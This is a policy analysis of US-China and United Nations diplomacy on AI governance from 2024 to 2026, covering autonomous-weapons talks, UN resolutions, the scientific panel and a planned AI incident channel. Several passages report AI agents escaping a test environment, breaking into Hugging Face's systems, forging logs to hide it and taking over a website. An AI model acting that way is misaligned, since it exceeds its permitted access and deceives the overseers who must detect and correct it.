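The American vote on autonomous weapons changed, while China's stayed the same. China abstained in 2024 too, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024). Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French Institute of International Relations, called this a "carefully cultivated ambiguity" in an AFP report published by The Times of Israel as *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’*. She told Excélsior (*Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*) that China says it favors a binding agreement once conditions are ripe. China has also defined the weapons narrowly, listing among their basic features in a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks that nobody can stop them once they have started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban on it would restrict China very little.

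The most revealing vote was on an Assembly resolution that asked for human control over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, pending their total elimination. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, report that every nuclear-armed state opposed the resolution or abstained. The resolution went further than the Lima statement of a year earlier because it covered the whole system around a launch decision, including networks that carry warnings and orders. Its opening lines call disarmament the only absolute guarantee against nuclear war. According to ETV Bharat (2026), 75 states repeated the call for human control in December 2026 at a conference on the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which none of the nine nuclear-armed states attended.

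### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 2023 the members told their experts to draft elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons but did not decide whether it would be binding.

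The Dutch chair of the group wrote a "rolling text" and revised it after each session. By September 2026 more than 70 states considered it a good enough basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group adopted the final version by consensus on September 4. Compromise weakened the text. РБК-Україна, a Ukrainian news agency, reported later that month that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the draft and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike.

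A review conference in November was supposed to decide the next step. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed negotiating a treaty within a year. The United States had suggested five years of work on a non-binding text. Russia held up the agenda on the first day and would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final report (Løvold 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). The members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. The experts are to recommend in 2028 whether the instrument should be binding.

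Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the agreement to extend the UN talks a "significant achievement," though the secretary-general had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, complained in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) that states had agreed just to talk "for the 14th year." Both are partly right, because the experts no longer have to agree first that there should be an instrument, but any member can still refuse to make it binding.

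Campaigners accused both the United States and Russia of blocking stronger language, but complained mostly about Russia. Diplomats told The Guardian, according to РБК-Україна, that Russia stalled deliberately while the American delegation looked for a statement that everyone could accept. The Americans mentioned that Trump and Xi had discussed human control of autonomous weapons, but still resisted a treaty. South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany also preferred a non-binding agreement. China was among the countries that expressed support for a new protocol or openness to one. It risked little by doing so, because Russia and the United States were certain to prevent a binding mandate.

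### Is military AI the hardest subject for rivals?

The few understandings that American and Chinese leaders have reached on AI, first in Lima and then in Shenzhen in November 2026, mostly concern military decisions. Many people assume that military AI must be an especially hard subject for rivals to agree on, since armies guard their secrets and a weakness can lose a war. Leaders have still reached agreements on it because it includes some of the easiest promises for rivals to make, as well as some of the hardest.

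Keeping humans in charge of nuclear launches is an easy promise because each government is better off with human control whatever the other does. A president or party leader who let a computer decide would give up the most important power of the office, and would gain nothing if the rival kept human control. According to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, American officials had called human control "long-stated U.S. policy" before Lima, and a national security memo of October 2024 had already ruled out letting a computer decide.

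Autonomous weapons present the opposite incentives. A drone that needs an operator's approval depends on a radio link, which the enemy can jam, and it has to wait for the answer. An army that keeps this safeguard while its enemy drops it may lose battles. Both armies might prefer that everyone keep a human in the decision, but each does best if only the other does. A promise to keep the safeguard therefore needs a reliable way to detect cheating, and none exists for software that an army can change overnight. Even after an attack, public information does not always show how far humans were involved, as A News points out. The wreckage may show what a drone could do, but not whether someone approved its last strike.

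The nuclear promise can hardly be checked either. A foreign government would need to see the computers in a command post, the procedures for using them, and how much weight officers give to the computers' advice. No nuclear power would show these to a rival, because they would also reveal how to disrupt its response to an attack. The promise therefore works only because both sides want to keep it.

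The promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches gives the other side almost no information, because a government secretly planning an automatic launch system would make the same promise. It still has some value. If missiles become faster and leaders have less time to decide, officers may press for automatic retaliation. The Soviet Union built a system, Perimeter, that let a few officers in a bunker launch a retaliation if the leadership was dead. Opponents of such plans could cite the public promise. It also gives the two governments an agreed phrase from which to begin talks on early warning or on AI that recommends a response. A limit in those areas would change what their armies do, but neither government has accepted one.

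### What the host countries can still do

The Netherlands and South Korea began as conveners. The Dutch have since achieved more as formulators in Geneva, where they drafted a text that the United States, Russia and China all allowed through in September. No REAIM summit has achieved as much with the great powers since 2023. The result came from years of revision under a mandate that avoided the question of law.

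The A Coruña signatories can also agree on rules among themselves. They include three nuclear powers (Britain, France and Pakistan) and Ukraine, which is using AI in a war. If these countries tested their systems to a common standard and told one another about failures, they would learn which rules work in practice. RSIS (2026) doubts that there will be a fourth summit and thinks that any further one should do more than produce outcome documents. A year earlier, it argued that the Seoul Blueprint would achieve little unless countries committed resources to it. The expert commission that advised the summits proposed a permanent dialogue and a network of specialists, which would be much easier to arrange than a treaty and would not need American or Chinese consent.

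A more ambitious option is to negotiate a treaty outside the consensus rule. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, has suggested doing so in the General Assembly, where 163 states just voted for negotiations. The model is the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which Canada and others concluded without the United States, Russia or China. Many countries destroyed their stocks, and even some that had not joined became embarrassed to use the mines. But since 2025, five European countries that border Russia or its ally Belarus have decided to leave the treaty because they feared an enemy not bound by it.

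The same fear would hinder a treaty against autonomous weapons, and it already divides the host countries. South Korea, which faces a nuclear-armed North Korea, helped to start the summits but opposed binding law in Geneva. According to the South China Morning Post, Robin Geiss, head of the UN's disarmament research institute, said in Beijing that a global convention on military AI was unrealistic for now. He added that countries broadly agree that humanitarian law applies to AI weapons and that humans must keep control over the use of force. The host countries can work out what those principles require of an operator, a commander or a software supplier, so that a usable draft is ready if either power changes its mind.

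## The United Nations as a meeting ground (2024 to 2026)

UNESCO and other United Nations agencies had worked on AI for years before the United States and China took the subject to the General Assembly in 2024. On March 21 the Assembly adopted its first resolution devoted to AI, proposed by the United States, and on July 1 it adopted one proposed by China. Both passed without a vote because no country asked for one. Each government co-sponsored the other's resolution, and the White House cited this in its account of the Lima summit that November. By February 2026 the United States was almost alone in voting against the Assembly's work on AI.

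### The two resolutions of 2024

The American resolution, co-sponsored by more than 120 countries, was about "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and its use in economic development. Governments agreed to encourage testing before AI systems are released, and to stop using systems that cannot be operated in line with human rights law. They also promised to help developing countries get access to AI.

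The Chinese resolution, which had more than 140 co-sponsors, was about capacity-building, the United Nations' term for helping countries acquire the skills, computing power and institutions they need to use and govern AI. It also called for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment." Beijing almost certainly had American export controls in mind, but the phrase does not mention any country or policy, so Washington could accept it.

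The American resolution gives much more space to testing and human rights, while the Chinese one contains little about dangerous models. Both are non-binding and cover only non-military uses. Neither mentions that people might lose control of advanced AI, a fear governments had expressed at Bletchley less than five months before the first resolution. The whole General Assembly backed the resolutions, compared with 28 countries for the Bletchley Declaration, but governments won this wider support by dropping almost everything specific to frontier AI.

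American diplomats had spent months negotiating their draft with other members, including China and Russia, and its promises to developing countries made it awkward for China to oppose. China's own resolution then referred to the American one and reused the words "safe, secure and trustworthy." The United States could hardly reject a resolution devoted to narrowing the gap in AI between rich and poor countries, because it had just asked the Assembly to do the same. Relations were also improving, and officials from the two countries held their Geneva talks between the adoption of the two resolutions.

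### The "main channel" and its opponent

Chinese officials call the United Nations the "main channel" for governing AI. Each country has one vote in the General Assembly, and China often negotiates there alongside the Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries. At the launch of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in September 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu asked for "equal participation, equal decision-making and equal benefits," according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting* (2025). Equal decision-making suits China, which trails the United States in computing power but has many supporters in the General Assembly.

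China also works to keep those countries' support. China and Zambia chair a group of countries that promotes AI capacity-building, and more than 120 representatives attended its meeting in New York in May 2026, according to Fudan University's *Thematic Meeting of the Group of Friends on International Cooperation* (2026).

The United Nations also lets Beijing discuss access and safety together. In July 2026 China submitted a position paper to a United Nations body on cybersecurity. Global Times' *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (2026) reports that China opposed "technological monopolies" and wanted every country to be able to choose its own AI products without having to take sides. In the same paper, China proposed a global system for testing how much cybersecurity risk large models pose, which was a more specific safety proposal than anything in the 2024 resolutions.

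The Trump administration sees the same voting arithmetic as a danger. It does not want to give international bodies authority over standards that Russia and China could shape, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026). It prefers to work with like-minded countries, and has left several international bodies and cut funding for others. A State Department official still saw some use in coordinating on harms that have already occurred.

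America's lead in AI cannot fully explain this resistance. The Biden administration had the same lead and tighter chip controls than its predecessors, yet it still took its resolution to the General Assembly. It apparently thought the United States had enough influence to shape what the Assembly adopted. The Trump administration objects to the Assembly having any role.

### The scientific panel

In 2024 an advisory body to Secretary-General António Guterres recommended an international scientific panel on AI, and that September governments committed to the panel and a regular dialogue in the Global Digital Compact. The General Assembly adopted the rules for both without a vote on August 26, 2025. At the same meeting, the United States demanded a vote on a routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics and cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations'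 *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. It could have done the same to the AI resolution. Four weeks later, on the eve of the Dialogue's launch, the United States opposed the plan in the Security Council, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*.

More than 2,600 people were candidates for the 40 seats on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, according to Particle's *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote* (2026). The ITU, UNESCO and the United Nations' digital office reviewed the candidates, and Guterres recommended a list. Members come from universities, companies, governments and campaign groups, and serve three-year terms from February 12, 2026.

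The Assembly normally approves such lists without a vote, but the United States asked for one. The list passed 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed, and 72 members did not vote. China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favor, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine said it did so because the Russian expert had close ties to Russian state institutions.

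The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence," according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). She told the Assembly to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to regulate technologies that would decide the century's economic and strategic competition. China's delegate asked the panel to make capacity-building a "core issue." Britain's delegate wanted the members to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and settling disagreements.

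Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, chair the panel. In its first report, the panel warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users," as quoted in UN Geneva's *AI Governance* (2026). It also found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling them lag behind. The report put this concern, which the 2024 resolutions had left out, into a United Nations document.

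The panel makes no policy recommendations. The Assembly had asked for non-prescriptive reports, and according to Brookings, the co-chairs argued that recommendations would politicize the panel's evidence. Avoiding recommendations also weakens the American charge of overreach, because a summary of research does not regulate anyone. But the panel's own report describes a drawback. The members warn that by the time the evidence on a danger is clear, it may be too late to act, and they leave governments to work out what acting early would involve.

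### Geneva, July 6 and 7, 2026

The first session of the Global Dialogue was open to all 193 member states, and 163 sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). More than 60 ministers came. China sent its industry minister, Li Lecheng, and the United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science and technology office.

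Li repeated that the United Nations should be the main channel and offered to help other countries, especially in the global South, develop AI, according to China Electronics News' *李乐成出席联合国首届人工智能治理全球对话* (2026). He also promised to work on open-source technology and on governance standards with broad support. Jia Guide, China's ambassador to the United Nations in Geneva, defined "digital sovereignty" as the right to choose AI products without pressure to take sides, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). Strickland spoke about adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. Washington sent an adviser, which avoided a boycott without signaling that it considered the meeting important.

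China Electronics News also reported that Chinese members of the scientific panel spoke in the sessions and presented China's achievements in AI and its experience governing the technology. Panel members are supposed to serve in a personal capacity. The newspaper took its account partly from the industry ministry's social media channel, which had a reason to present the scientists as a national team, so the scientists may not have seen their remarks that way. Still, reports like this make it easier for Washington to dismiss the panel.

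The organizers had spent six months collecting more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. This does not mean that governments dismissed safety, since most of them, as at the New Delhi summit, had no frontier developer to supervise and feared being left out. But governments are the only participants who can make rules, and their ranking matches what China had asked of the panel in February.

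In his opening speech, Guterres put safety first among four priorities and capacity third. He asked for common minimum standards for frontier systems and common ways to evaluate their risks, according to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. He also planned to propose a global fund to pay for skills, data and computing power in poorer countries.

The co-chairs, diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia, summed up the session in four areas of agreement, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces:

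- AI can help development, if countries weigh its risks and build real capacity.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills need investment and cooperation.
- Human rights, and children in particular, need protection.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Safe and trustworthy AI was one of the Dialogue's four themes, but none of these points deals with testing or controlling frontier models. In a discussion that Brookings summarized, some participants found the session abstract, while others considered it the first real chance for governments in the global South to influence AI governance. Both descriptions seem fair, and the second explains why so many ministers attended.

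### The Security Council, September 23, 2026

Unlike the General Assembly, the Security Council can impose obligations on states, but any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution. The Council first discussed the dangers of AI in 2023, when China warned against letting the technology become a "runaway horse," according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. In September 2026, France called a Council meeting during the Assembly's annual gathering of leaders and invited the heads of the companies that build AI models.

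Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to check that the others were keeping their commitments, and finally a worldwide incident alert system, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). He also asked for common standards for testing models, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

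The order is sensible because the first step would add little to either country's obligations. The United States and China already belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, and this step would only ban using AI for biological weapons. Nobody can check compliance with the convention, however, and Amodei's next step would have to solve that problem for software, which is easier to hide than a germ laboratory.

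OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman also called for rapid sharing of incident reports. He told the council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone," as quoted in The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. He added that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again. Roytburg observes that this undercuts the industry's usual claim that competition makes slowing down impossible.

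Bengio went furthest by calling for governments to license frontier AI, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. Licensing would go beyond tests and reports by giving regulators the power to refuse permission. It would also be the hardest of these proposals for Washington to accept. Bengio chairs a panel that avoids recommendations, and advocating a policy in the Security Council makes it harder to keep the panel's work separate from advocacy, even if he spoke only for himself.

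Pakistan's foreign minister considered human control over AI the top priority, but warned that measures taken in the name of safety must not become "instruments of denial of technology." Pakistan is a founding member of China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Roytburg took the remark as a criticism of American chip controls, or of rules that would favor a few leading models over open-source ones. Either criticism would concern a real problem. A licensing requirement can keep a dangerous model off the market, but it can also limit competition to the companies that can afford a license.

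Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, which distributes open models, told the council that OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment that summer and broken into his company's systems. The safeguards on closed American models kept his team from using them for defense, so it used an open Chinese model. The incident supports Pakistan's point that restrictions can hurt defenders, though it also shows why companies need to contain and test their agents better.

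Pakistan does want limits on AI. At a council debate on November 24, its ambassador asked for steps to reduce the risk of miscalculation and for a rule against using AI to attack nuclear command systems, according to Anews' *Nuclear weapons must remain under human control* (2026). Rules on how armies behave would not keep Pakistan from buying chips or models, as rules on who may have the technology could.

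The United States had answered a day before the September meeting, when Donald Trump told the General Assembly that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He promised to encourage the technology and to watch it through the Department of Justice. Michael Kratsios then told the council that international bodies should help countries share good practice and build their own expertise. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. He also repeated China's usual call to give development and security equal weight.

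Yet that same week Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that Washington and Beijing notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Amodei and Altman had asked the council for a similar worldwide arrangement. Washington therefore accepted part of the idea but refused to pursue it through the United Nations, where other countries would have had a say in its design.

### The United Nations as a mediator

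The United Nations has been an effective convener. It brought both powers to the same meetings in Geneva and New York while their own coalitions were dividing other countries. It has done much less in the other mediation roles. There is no public sign that its officials carried AI proposals between Washington and Beijing, which did not need an intermediary. Nor was it the formulator of the 2024 resolutions, which the two governments wrote themselves.

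The scientific panel could come closest to that role. Sweden's seismologists helped the Cold War rivals by showing what instruments could detect, and the panel might do something similar for AI if it found a reliable way to measure a model's dangers. But the seismologists worked with experts sent by both blocs, whereas the American government voted against the panel's membership. It can therefore disregard a finding it dislikes more easily than if it had helped appoint the panel.

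The United Nations is weakest as a manipulator, because it controls no chips, models or market that either power wants. Washington can withhold funding, so it has more leverage over the organization than the organization has over it. The Security Council can make legally binding decisions, but both rivals can veto them.

The UN's universal membership has some value because no other forum gives a voice to every country without a frontier developer, and those countries could suffer as badly as any other from a cyberattack or an engineered disease. A vote such as 117 to 2 also draws attention to the countries that refuse, although this isolation has had no visible effect on American policy. China gives up very little by supporting the UN as the main channel for AI governance while the UN places no limits on Chinese laboratories. China abstained when the General Assembly voted in 2025 on AI in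 nuclear command systems.

The history of the Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests that universal membership would be more useful once the main powers have agreed. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of that treaty, and other governments then amended and joined it through the United Nations. If Washington and Beijing agreed on rules for testing or reporting, the UN, with its 193 members, could extend them to the many countries that will use and adapt the models. But universal membership cannot produce the first agreement, and it may delay one by tying safety to disputes over access.

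The Dialogue may not last long enough to serve this purpose. Its second session is due in New York in May 2027, and the Assembly has not authorized any after that. The panel's mandate runs until February 2029, so unless governments renew the Dialogue, there will be no session to discuss the panel's last report.

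## The return to direct talks: Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen (April to December 2026)

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company did not release it to the public. About five weeks later, American and Chinese officials were discussing an emergency line for AI, and by November Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had met three times. The two governments have agreed in writing to hold talks on AI and to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. No other government brokered the agreement, and the two sides have published very little about how the talks or the channel will work.

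### Why Claude Mythos alarmed both governments

Large programs contain flaws that let outsiders break in. Anyone who finds one before the program's makers do can use it against any computer running the program until the makers fix it. Few people used to have the skill to find serious flaws. In Global Times' *Chinese cybersecurity expert*, Chen Libo, a security engineer at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, says it is now "a fairly ordinary skill" for anyone with a frontier model. This favors attackers, because they need only one flaw while defenders have to fix them all.

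The American government mainly feared that the wrong people would get Mythos or a similar model. In May, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he wanted "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models" (TAG24, *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). American officials also worried that a Chinese company would build a model with the same abilities.

The Chinese government had no access to Mythos, and a country without such a model finds its own security flaws more slowly than an attacker who has one. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) describes a government that promotes open AI to the world but privately fears one closed American model. In September Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. He did not accuse anyone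 of using them against China, as Martin (2026) notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*.

Before Trump's May visit to Beijing, shared alarm over Mythos prompted quiet discussions about reviving talks on an emergency channel, according to officials cited in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*. Mythos was probably not the only cause, since Trump and Xi had already named AI as a promising subject in Busan the previous October. But no talks had followed, and Biden's former adviser Jake Sullivan said the Trump administration's attitude had changed "in the past few weeks."

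### Beijing, May 2026

Trump's visit to China was the first by an American president since 2017. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit covers Boeing aircraft, soybeans, beef, rare earths and two new boards to manage trade and investment, but does not mention AI.

Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that on May 19, in answer to a reporter's question, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed that the presidents had exchanged views on AI and agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on it. The only official text from May that mentions the dialogue came from the Chinese government.

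The Americans confirmed the dialogue in television interviews, which Geopolitechs collected. Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol" on best practices. Trump was more doubtful. He told Fox News that guardrails were hard to propose "when we are competing with each other," then added that "we want to have some guardrails."

Bessent had picked a subject on which the two governments' interests largely coincide, since neither wants criminals or terrorists to have powerful models. But a rule to prevent that would require bigger changes from China, because anyone can download many of the best Chinese models, and China would have to restrict such releases.

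Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Tsinghua University, expected broader talks than those of 2024 and suggested that the governments might also compare how they manage AI's effects on society, such as youth unemployment. He advised them to discuss chips in separate meetings. Chinese demands over chips had helped to stall the dialogue after the 2024 Geneva meeting, and by September 2026 the Americans were insisting that chips be discussed separately.

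### Accusations, limits on access and rogue agents

Both governments prepared for the talks while accusing or restricting each other's companies. On April 23 the White House said that Chinese organizations were copying American models on an industrial scale, according to Reuters' *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distilling of AI Models* (2026). The alleged method was distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers and so avoids part of the cost of building it. American companies suspected that Chinese users had opened thousands of fake accounts to collect the answers. Beijing blocked Meta's purchase of a Chinese-founded company that makes an AI agent.

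In June, Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to help build Kimi K3. That month, the Trump administration pressed Anthropic to disable access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

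Limits like these hinder attackers and copiers, but they also hinder defenders abroad. Global Times reports that many Chinese companies cannot use the leading foreign models, and that asking these models security questions can trigger identity checks or account suspensions. One person in the Chinese industry called this a new technological chokepoint.

Washington did much less to restrict its own developers. In June, Trump signed an order allowing the government to review frontier models for cybersecurity risks before release, but companies take part voluntarily. Officials had not published the criteria by early September, according to the Reuters report *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026). Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters that Chinese officials doubted whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough.

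Events over the summer gave them some reason for doubt. In late August OpenAI and outside researchers disclosed that nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models had carried out the July break-in at Hugging Face and forged logs to hide it. Reuters then reported that OpenAI agents had also taken over a German website in the spring and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents. Around the same time, China's internet regulator warned publicly of "extreme AI loss of control risks."

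According to American participants, Chinese delegates in Geneva two years earlier had treated runaway AI as an academic worry. An American company had now supplied a real case. A blog linked to Chinese state media concluded that any limits on frontier AI should apply equally to both countries' models.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

People briefed on the planned agenda told Reuters that the Americans wanted to cooperate on monitoring cyberattacks carried out by AI, and proposed that laboratories in both countries "police themselves" and share information to prevent such attacks. The Americans also planned to raise distillation. Chinese officials repeatedly told them that they regarded the AI talks as a major result of the coming summit.

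Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York a few days before the summit. Roytburg reports that China's commerce ministry announced the meeting as the two countries' first dialogue on AI, though it was the first only in the new series. Bessent stressed an American proposal that each government notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. The choice of negotiators matters because the two men also handle trade, and both governments had a trade truce to protect.

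The presidents took different positions in public. On the morning of September 24, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is," and that this was China's position too. A few hours later, Xi stood beside him at the White House and said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control." The Business Times' *'Under human control': Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit* (2026) described this as the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

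*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported on September 25 that the summit had ended without a formal agreement on AI. The White House published a fact sheet announcing one that night, and the Chinese government published its own version the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both versions, which are nearly identical apart from the name of the technology. The two governments had evidently negotiated the wording, as they had with the sentence on nuclear weapons in Lima.

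The two governments did not agree on what to call the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced both sides would refer to AI as "super intelligence." China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording," as Mint reported, and continued to write "AI." The difference could cause confusion because researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people, which nobody has reported building. An American official who reports an "SI incident" might mean an accident with ordinary commercial software.

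The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The agreement did not cover chips. Roytburg lists looser chip controls among Xi's main requests that week. But Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said advanced chips were not part of the negotiations and called them "the crown jewels of American technology", according to ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead*.

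### What the dialogue and the incident channel cover

Bessent gave the fullest American description in a November 10 speech reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi gave a shorter one after the Washington summit, according to PTI's *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026).

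| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Agreed in writing | Exchange views on risks and benefits; set up a channel for SI incidents | The same, but for AI incidents |
| Next round | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Added in speeches and remarks | Compare methods of testing models before release; keep human judgment in command; avoid misunderstandings; give quick notice of serious incidents | Prevent misuse and abuse of AI; keep AI under human control |
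| What counts as an incident | Not public | Not public |
| Who staffs the channel | Not public | Not public |
| What follows an alert | Not public | Not public |

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's summary omitted the subjects Bessent added. Tsinghua University's security center, CISS, faults Beijing for not publishing a clear agenda of its own, because this lets the United States define much of the dialogue. Beijing may prefer to keep its options open, in which case Bessent's list shows only what Washington hopes to discuss.

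The channel could give each government a way to ask questions in a crisis, as the 1963 hotline did. The hotline's founders never had to define an emergency, because leaders used the line when they saw fit. Bessent has described a more demanding use, in which each government promptly notifies the other of a serious incident involving its own models. The two governments would need a shared definition of an incident. A government that gives notice would also have to admit a failure to its rival, and might reveal what its companies' models can do.

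Several specialists suggested definitions of an incident in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thought the most likely trigger for an alert was an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished research accidents from deliberate attacks and said anything involving nuclear command systems should quickly reach the two leaders.

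The Hugging Face break-in might have required an alert under Triolo's test if the company had been Chinese. Under Chan's test, it probably would not have, although there were hundreds of agents and they forged records. A low threshold would produce many alerts about minor intrusions, which officials might stop reading, but a high one would miss the early, harmless cases from which both governments could learn how such agents behave.

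A government whose agents had attacked on purpose could use the channel to call the attack an accident, so the other side would need evidence before believing the message. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, worries about the opposite error, in which one country mistakes a real malfunction for an attack. According to EconoTimes, he argues that the two governments lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond.

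A government also cannot report what it does not know about, so Triolo thinks both countries must first require their major AI companies to report serious incidents at home. The public learned of the Hugging Face break-in more than a month after it happened. Greer noted that most governments have no AI department, so officials do not know whom to call. Triolo suggested technical staff in existing safety institutes or new regulators as contacts.

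A change of government could also end the arrangement. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes the collapse of the Geneva channel after the 2024 election mainly to its staffing. The new channel has more senior leaders, but Bessent will leave office by the time Trump does, and neither government has named the permanent officials who would keep it going.

### New controls before Shenzhen

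On October 16, three weeks after the Washington summit, China's government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would require approval to deploy restricted models overseas, but not to let foreigners use them through a website or app. It would exempt technology already made public through open releases. The government said one aim was to prevent misuse.

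If so, the proposal could help with Bessent's worry about criminals obtaining strong models, because Beijing would decide which models leave the country. Beijing could also withhold them from countries that have come to depend on them, as Washington can with chips. Until the ministry publishes a final list, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

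On November 16, three days before Trump and Xi met again, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips. Earlier controls had stopped sales to China, but Chinese companies could still rent time on the same chips in data centers abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

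Washington does allow some sales. Bessent said the most advanced chip that China could buy under license was NVIDIA's H200, which is not the company's best, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said Chinese companies had ordered few of them because they were trying to build their own. He has an interest in saying that the policy works, but if he is right, chips may have become a less urgent demand for Beijing than they were in Geneva. That would help explain why Beijing now accepts a dialogue that excludes them.

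Neither government suspended the dialogue over the other's controls. China had also attended the Bletchley summit in 2023, two weeks after Washington tightened its chip rules. But the 2026 dialogue is between the two rivals alone, with no host country that either might regret turning down. The tariff cuts and farm purchases being negotiated at the same summits gave both governments a reason to keep talking that had little to do with AI.

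### Shenzhen, November 2026

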